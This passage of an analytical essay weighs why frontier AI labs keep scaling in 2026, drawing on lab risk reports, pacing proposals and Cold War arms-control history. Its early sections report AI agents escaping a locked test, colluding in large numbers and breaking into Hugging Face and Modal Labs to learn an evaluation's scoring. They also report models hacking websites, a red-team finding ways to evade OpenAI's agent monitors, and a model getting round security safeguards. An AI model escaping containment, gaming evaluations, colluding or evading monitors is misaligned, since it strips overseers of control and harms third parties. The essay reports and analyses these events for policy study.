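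Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also failed to notice, during one of its own evaluations, that its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records, after OpenAI had discovered a much more serious problem.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to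 be aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

The Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards mainly before a release, unless a model reaches the Critical level. These agents did their damage during a test, before any customer was involved. A lab's margin can therefore be good for the models it sells but poor for those it is still testing.

OpenAI also had gaps in its monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They examined the monitoring system as it stood on the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and found several ways an agent could have avoided it. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It now monitors all such runs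 for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

Because of these gaps in monitoring, OpenAI couldn't know how rare misbehaviour was in those runs and had little basis for saying there was none, although the gaps don't show that any occurred.

The premise that labs have reached adequate safety margins is therefore only partly true. Catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was probably low in mid-2026, but neither company knew its own safeguards as well as it thought. A lab's mistaken belief that its margin is adequate can still help test its motives, because a lab acts on what it believes.

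### What followed each judgement

Anthropic kept releasing stronger models after every favourable assessment. It had reached Opus 4.6 nine months after Opus 4, and it announced Mythos Preview two months later. A newsletter article about that model described the jump in its title, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June. It published its August report on the 14th, and by 1 September another new Anthropic model led Artificial Analysis' ranking. Mythos 5.2 followed in November.

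Anthropic held some models back, however. It released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and the August report disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that Anthropic planned to keep for its own use. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be too specialised or too dangerous to sell, or that Anthropic may worry about speeding up its competitors. Whatever the reason, Anthropic gave up sales of Model 2 but could still use it to help build the next model.

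Spending rose too. Even with Anthropic's huge commitments, Mowshowitz expected it to need more computing power than it had already ordered.

Training compute, the computing power used to make a model, is harder to follow because the leading labs no longer publish it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had been growing four to five times a year. If judging their safeguards adequate made labs scale faster, one might expect that growth to have sped up since. METR saw Anthropic's private figures during an 11-week study that ended in October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though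 other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. In November it published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, although standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown. The faster progress began months before the break-in, so OpenAI evidently didn't wait until it was monitoring all its training runs before speeding up.

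This timing does not show that judging safeguards adequate caused a lab to scale. Under their policies, the labs assess a model's risks around the time they release it, so favourable assessments and new models appear together. A lab that has already decided to sell a model has a strong reason to finish its safeguards, so the decision to release could lead to the favourable assessment. Training also takes months, so Anthropic must have started work on the model it had released by 1 September long before it published its August report.

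A better comparison would be a lab that claimed no safety margin. The nearest case may be xAI. Elon Musk has said it has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. xAI also kept building frontier models. Labs seem to keep scaling whether or not they claim a margin, though one company with an unusual owner is weak evidence.

Labs slowed down a little when a safety margin turned out to be missing. Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, and that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But OpenAI had announced Astra by September. The missing margin apparently affected what OpenAI did for only a few weeks and did not end its plans to build stronger models.

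### Why a margin does not last

A country that needs 400 warheads left after an attack has enough as long as 400 would survive. It may need more if the enemy builds missile defences or more accurate missiles, but adding another submarine doesn't make its own deterrent inadequate. A lab, however, can lose its safety margin by training a stronger model, because it measured that margin for an earlier model and the old assessment doesn't cover the one it is now using.

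Suppose a lab will accept a 1 per cent chance each year that its models cause a catastrophe, and its current model carries a risk of 0.4 per cent. If every new generation doubles the risk unless safeguards improve, the next model carries 0.8 per cent and the one after it 1.6 per cent, which is over the limit. To stay at 0.4 per cent, the lab has to halve the risk that each new generation would otherwise carry. If it starts producing a generation every three months instead of every six, its safety researchers have half as long to do this.

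The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a buffer for growth, calling for tests that would still give warning if a model grew sixfold. In October 2024 the company made this requirement more general because the science of testing wasn't good enough to say how large the buffer should be. In an example in Anthropic's current policy, models improve as much each year as they would from a ninefold increase in scale, counting both extra computing power and better methods. At that pace, they would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months, or five if progress doubled in speed.

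Anthropic was relaxed about buffers in 2024 partly because it saw models improving fairly smoothly as they grew. It was less relaxed after the jump to Mythos Preview, and it wrote a separate assessment for that model, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its August assessment that dangerous abilities and tendencies could "change suddenly with scale". If they did, a lab that trains a much larger model might go from a comfortable margin to none in a single step.

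The tests also become less useful as models improve. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best tests of automated research had "saturated", meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure their limits. Anthropic still rated the risk low, but with less confidence. Military planners had a similar problem when enemy forces were hard to count. They could still calculate how many of their own missiles would survive a warhead of a given accuracy, whereas a lab has to keep developing new tests to find out what its own model can do.

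### A threshold that Anthropic met in advance

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. A day earlier, it had said its newest model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic meets the threshold if either a model could replace its researchers or the pace of progress doubles.

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model didn't seem close to replacing the researchers. It concluded that the model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

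A doubling counts if Anthropic sees or expects twice as much progress in a year as it would have made without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has ever sustained without such help. Automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and progress must be likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. Anthropic reached its finding by applying this test to its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models.

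Doubling the pace is a demanding standard, because progress compounds. In the policy's example, a year of progress at the old pace is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, so two such years in one would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The table applies the same arithmetic to the estimates of how much Anthropic has sped up. The last column is only illustrative, since METR measured progress on well-defined tasks and the policy covers AI capabilities as a whole.

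| Estimate | Pace compared with before | One year's progress, if it used to be ninefold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 times | Less than 81-fold |
| METR, from figures in the private August report | 1.97 times | 76-fold |
| METR's main estimate, October | About 2 times | About 81-fold |
| METR's lowest estimate | 1.1 times | 11-fold |
| METR's highest estimate | 2.9 times | Nearly 600-fold |
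| METR, counting other labs' models too | 1.4 times | 22-fold |

The range is too wide for anyone to be confident about which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Anthropic was less sure in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the August report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, though, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

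Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is reasonable if rivals are racing, but it means competition also makes a lab's margin harder for anyone else to judge. The forecasts behind the November finding are mostly secret too, and the filing doesn't name the future models or give the dates when Anthropic expects them.

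Anthropic had also changed the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date its August report covered. Under the new wording, AI could greatly speed up research without triggering the threshold, as long as overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic explained that it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace wouldn't indicate. Mowshowitz expects labs to find a way around their thresholds when crossing one seems harmless. The July change could be an example, but the November finding is evidence against that, because Anthropic said it had met the threshold when it could probably have waited for clearer evidence.

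The policy didn't require a pause at that point. It called for ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development that AI would search for threats, and systematic tests of the models' alignment. Anthropic was also supposed to become better than the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards, and to have an independent expert review its reports on all of these measures.

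Its industry-wide recommendations, which it doesn't promise to meet alone, go much further at this threshold and include protection against misuse by a lab's own chief executive. Under Appendix A, it would have to delay only if it was clearly ahead or its rivals were also being careful. It would have struggled to claim a clear lead because OpenAI's and Google's models were so close to its own.

The finding also left it unclear which models the policy's strictest rules cover. Those rules apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold, but Anthropic had crossed it because of its overall pace and its expectations. If Mythos 5.2 wasn't highly capable, perhaps no existing model was, and a rule about reports on such models would not yet apply. The rules on delay also cover a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so whether they apply can depend on when Anthropic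 expects its next model.

Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow. Zinner found no announcement of the finding outside the prospectus, where investors were more likely to see it than the public. The company went ahead with its share sale that month. At the end of November it postponed training its next model, though the policy doesn't clearly require the delay.

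### How the three views fare

The fear, gain and mistaken-belief views mostly predict more scaling after a favourable safety assessment. They differ more when something goes wrong or when a lab has to give up sales. Simple greed is the worst explanation for holding back Mythos Preview and Model 2, although a lab seeking a larger gain might accept the lost sales to speed up its research. After the break-in, many people at the labs called for a slower pace, as one would expect if they had underestimated the danger, but they still said no lab could slow down alone.

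| Episode | If fear drives the lab | If gain drives the lab | If a mistaken belief drives the lab | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic strengthens its protections, May 2025 | It keeps scaling while rivals do | It releases and sells the model, then builds a better one | It keeps scaling because it thinks it must | It released Opus 4 and went on to stronger models |
| Anthropic builds Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It keeps training, but may limit access | It sells the model as widely as it safely can | It treats the jump as proof that it must hurry | It limited access to partners and put Fable 5 on general sale in June |
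| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | It pauses briefly, then hurries to catch up | It pauses for as long as the damage threatens its business | It may rethink the race once the danger is plain | It paused training, backed calls for pacing and announced Astra by September |
| Anthropic raises its misalignment rating to low, August 2026 | It continues unless rivals slow down | It continues if it can still sell its models | It continues, trusting its own caution | It had a new top-ranked model out by 1 September |
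| Anthropic meets its research threshold, November 2026 | It delays if it is clearly ahead or rivals are careful | It uses the faster research to extend its lead | It slows down if it now thinks that winning is too risky | It completed its share sale, then postponed its next training run |

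## Whether assurance about rivals would slow the labs

If fear of rivals drives the labs, evidence that those rivals are holding back should slow them, even if their own models are no safer than before. Nobody knows yet whether it would, because no lab has had good evidence that all its rivals were doing so. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other similar assurance in the 1970s. Between July and November 2026, lab employees, lab leaders and the White House each tried to arrange it for AI.

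### How states reassure each other

Promises alone seldom reassure anyone. In 1982 the Soviet Union pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but most Western governments gave the pledge little weight, since a state planning a surprise attack would have made the same one. A costly signal is more convincing because a hostile state would be unwilling to send it. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. He was giving up forces he would have needed to invade the West. Such gestures are difficult, according to Kydd's work on trust, because they must be large enough that a greedy state wouldn't make them, yet small enough for a frightened state to risk.

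Rivals can also agree on limits that each can check for itself. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. The Interim Agreement froze land-based missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and capped submarine launchers at 710 and 950 respectively. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and both promised not to hide them or interfere with the satellites. A joint commission discussed suspected breaches. No court could punish a breach, but if one side broke the limits, the other could stop complying.

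The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country two missile-defence sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. By keeping both countries vulnerable, the treaty removed much of the need for the extra missiles that McNamara had warned about. Giving up defences was also a credible sign that a country wasn't planning a first strike, because an attacker would want defences against the few enemy missiles that survived. Cheating was slow because a nationwide defence needed huge radars that took years to build. American satellites found an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, before it was working, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to tear the radar down.

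The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the SALT limits but built up weapons the limits didn't cover. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside, and the Interim Agreement didn't limit warheads, so the spread of MIRVs continued. The agreement also left out bombers, and the Americans developed cruise missiles for theirs. SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with the counting problem by treating every missile of a type tested with several warheads as if it carried them. The US Senate never approved it, though both sides largely kept to it until 1986.

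### From a petition to an outline for a law

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 left the terms of a slowdown to governments, so it contained no limit that anyone could check or break. Axios reported that one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that labs had to coordinate to survive. The letter gave each lab's leaders some reason to think that their rivals' staff would support a slowdown, but those employees don't decide when a training run starts.

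In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access its employees have. The evaluators would check the lab's safety practices, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

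Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. Of the three steps, this one is the most useful for reassurance, because an evaluator could tell rivals whether a lab was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. But the steps, as Amodei listed them, included no numerical values for the limits and no penalty for breaking them. Altman also backed independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, while saying that pacing didn't mean stopping innovation.

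OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, an internal team should check the monitoring, an independent auditor should test it, and a committee of independent directors should oversee all of this. None of these controls limits how fast a company develops AI, and the audits do little to reassure a rival because the auditors report to the company's own board.

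The accord carries no legal penalty either. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei thought it only "a start". The companies' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards may prove more useful, because those meetings could eventually serve some of the functions of the SALT commission.

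Amodei went much further in November, with an outline for legislation. Labs would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The outline also includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a lab couldn't use it to improve future models, and an agency could extend that period.

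The government could also stop a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's call for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new rules. This proposal is the only one of the year's four attempts that would give anyone the power to stop a lab, but no legislature has passed it.

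### Anthropic slows down alone

Anthropic took some of these steps without waiting for a law. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. If progress by January is too slow, the company will extend the delay.

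*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes several other measures. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited its own use of one model until it had done more tests. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to work on safety and security, having already moved dozens. In what it calls an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

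*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and he expects it to make up some of the lost time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what the measures would achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so its figures aren't an independent check.

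| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | None |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

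The pretraining delay has so little effect because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new AI model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, but the total delay would be shorter because researchers can spend each wait working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

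Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

### How much the delay tells rivals

A small delay could still matter if it persuaded other labs that Anthropic would match their slowdowns. Suppose OpenAI thinks Anthropic is equally likely to match a slowdown or exploit it. If a lab that would match has a 60 per cent chance of announcing a delay like this one, and a lab that would exploit has a 40 per cent chance, the announcement raises OpenAI's confidence that Anthropic would match only from 50 to 60 per cent. A much larger sacrifice would be stronger evidence, even if few labs of either kind would make it. If the chances were 30 per cent for a lab that would match and 3 per cent for one that would exploit, seeing Anthropic make that sacrifice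 would raise OpenAI's confidence to 91 per cent.

Anthropic's delay doesn't seem to have cost its shareholders much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Investors may have been responding to something else, or may think safer models will sell better, but they evidently weren't alarmed. As a signal, moving more than 100 skilled people probably involves a greater sacrifice, especially if they stay in their new jobs after January.

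Outsiders also can't yet tell how real the delay is, because a training run that hasn't begun looks the same whatever the reason. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining models and would have spent the next few weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public deception, but both were guessing.

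The delay is also a slight problem for the fear account, because Anthropic slowed down without any assurance that its rivals would. It may have felt safer than usual because OpenAI had recently been delayed too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after a model got round its security safeguards, and another commenter thought OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic was now losing. Alternatively, six weeks may be short enough for even a frightened lab to accept.

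OpenAI responded within hours with a proposal rather than a matching delay. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

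By 5 December the other labs had had less than a week to respond. Labs prepare large training runs months ahead, so even a lab that wanted to reciprocate Anthropic's restraint might show no visible sign of it until well into 2027. Its silence in the meantime could mean either that it was taking advantage of Anthropic or that it was still deciding.

### What stands in the way of a common limit

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and an agreement to bring out better models more slowly could look like such a restriction. Regulators would have reason to be suspicious, since a slower race would also suit labs that scale for profit. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. If Congress set the limit, the labs wouldn't have to make a private agreement.

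Each lab could also publish its own promise. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a lab should work out how fast it can safely advance and commit to going no faster, unless this would make it fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Such promises would give the labs some assurance about each other. But the exception, like the conditions in Anthropic's Appendix A, leaves each lab to judge its rivals for itself.

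A limit on capability would also be hard to define. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains how a lab could cheat. It could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite and it would appear incapable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to inspect the lab's training methods and data.

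Perplexity also measures progress only in pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Labs under a perplexity cap might therefore keep improving their models after pretraining, much as the superpowers put more warheads on the missiles they were allowed under the SALT freeze.

A related problem is that a lab could obey a cap while its researchers secretly kept discovering better methods, then use them all at once when the cap ended or the lab decided to break it. Spies might steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, because the extra time is worth having unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good. They would much prefer a cap that also limited the search for new methods.

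A waiting period might be easier to check. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a lab send an auditor a hash of each new model, a short fingerprint calculated from its exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterward, the lab could use the model only for safety testing. The hash reveals nothing about how the model works, but it prevents the lab from later claiming that it had submitted a different one. A dishonest lab could still use a model whose hash it never sent, so somebody, perhaps embedded evaluators, would also have to watch its computers. Those evaluators could see far more of a lab's activity than inspectors can learn about a missile silo from satellite images.

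An American limit would not bind China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei as answering that America has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This seems right for the waiting period, but it leaves little room for error. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and on Lifland's estimates a 60- to 90-day wait would use up two to five months of it.

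Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, longer than any lead the United States could have over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were still determined to race, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. Such a pause would be a costly signal on the scale of Gorbachev's, and nobody in the US government has offered anything like it. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit their missiles.

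Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning it wants rules that favor it over its competitors. The charge has some merit. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would mostly add to its rivals' costs. It has also just raised $81 billion, so it can afford paperwork that might seriously harm a start-up.

Defenders can reply that the waiting period would most affect whichever lab had the best model, since it applies only to models that are much more capable than earlier ones. Mowshowitz also reports that Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter rules, and wants to preserve companies' liability. A company seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite. The outline would probably burden small newcomers more than Amodei admits, but it seems poorly suited to protecting Anthropic from its largest competitors.

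### Which outcomes would favour fear or gain

A frightened lab and a greedy one could both support a common limit, but they should behave differently once it takes effect. Suppose every American lab has to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, and inspectors confirm that they all do. A frightened lab should be content to spend the time on safety. It should also welcome inspectors into its own offices, since its rivals would have to admit them too, and it might ask for a longer wait if the others had to accept the same.

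A lab that scales for gain would obey the limit but look for ways around it, such as spending more on whatever the limit left out and lobbying for a shorter wait or a higher threshold even while its rivals complied. Scaling up to the limit would be weaker evidence of this motive, because a frightened lab might do the same in case the agreement broke down. Fear of China could also explain some of the lobbying, but fear would be a very poor explanation if a lab still wanted looser rules after Chinese labs had accepted the same limit and inspectors had checked them.

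Smaller tests may come sooner. If OpenAI or Google postpones a large training run this winter and Anthropic then extends its own delay, that will fit the fear account's prediction that assurance about rivals slows labs. If Anthropic sticks to its January date whatever the others do, its rivals' pace probably matters less to it than its leaders have said. The new Congress also meets in January, amid growing calls for restrictions on AI. Companies have to report each quarter which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took.
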